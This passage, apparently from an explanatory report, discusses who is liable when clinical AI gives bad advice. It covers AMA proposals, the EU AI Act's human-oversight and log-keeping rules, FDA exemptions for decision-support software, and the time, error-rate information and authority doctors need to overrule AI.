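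Protecting doctors from liability whenever they reject AI advice would also reverse the incentive. If they could still lose a case for following the advice, their safest course would be to reject it whenever they had any doubt. That would encourage under-reliance, which led physicians in the CORA experiment to miss far more correct answers than over-reliance did. Protecting doctors who follow a defective product raises the opposite worry, that they will have less reason to check it.

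The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's other positions. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should remain "under the oversight of physicians". Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises its October framework, which assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who makes the final decision has considerable authority and control, but the vendor may know much more about where its program fails. On that principle, she should be accountable for ignoring a clear warning but not for a hidden defect.

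A narrower law could protect a doctor who records a sensible reason for disagreeing with the AI, and let jurors hear how often the AI is wrong in similar cases. Another option is to pay injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, as *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes.

### What European and American regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it ("automation bias" in the Act's text), and disregard or override its output.

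Under Article 26, hospitals must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Six months is short for some audits. For example, a breast cancer that appears 18 months after a normal screening result could reveal an error by the AI and the radiologist, but a hospital that kept logs for only six months would no longer have the log from that screening.

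The Act originally applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. Either way, the rules don't yet bind the makers of such devices or the hospitals that use them. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and partly matches what the AMA wants from American law.

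The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, exempts some decision-support software from its medical device rules if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), by an emergency physician who works for an AI company, describes this guidance, which the FDA updated in January 2026. A program that warns of dangerous drug interactions is a typical example of exempt software. Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, still counts as a device under a 2016 law.

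This exemption depends on doctors using their opportunity to review the AI's reasons. Jabbour's experiment is discouraging, because explanations gave clinicians no significant protection from a biased program. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, since a program that acts alone doesn't qualify. If the program qualifies, the vendor avoids FDA review and the doctor becomes the main safeguard against the program's errors.

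Hospitals may miss faults in AI programs that the FDA doesn't review. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals used it as decision support without FDA clearance, so only their own checks could protect patients from its errors.

### Time, information and authority to disagree

Making doctors responsible for overseeing AI does not make them good at it. Article 14's emphasis on awareness is a particular weakness, because even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. Doctors need at least three other things before a duty to oversee AI can help patients much.

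A radiologist needs time to read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. If she reads 60 CT scans in a shift and the second look takes two minutes, this adds two hours. If a hospital requires both readings without shortening her list, she is likely to rush the first, though even a rushed reading might impress a jury. Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention time, but the Act requires hospitals to give overseers "necessary support", which could include it.

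She also needs to know how often the AI is wrong for patients like the one in front of her. Cognizant argues that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for a system's hidden defects unless they can see how confident the system is. She won't learn the error rate from experience alone, since physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues kept believing false AI labels after seeing 60 outcomes. The vendor and the hospital are better placed to collect results from thousands of patients and report them to her.

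A doctor's authority to overrule an AI depends partly on what happens after she disagrees with it. Radiologists in the MASAI trial dismissed most of the AI's highest-risk flags, so in practice they were free to overrule it. But if a hospital requires a written explanation only when a doctor rejects the AI's advice, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing and gives a lawyer more to challenge. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the doctor agreed, would remove that advantage of agreeing.
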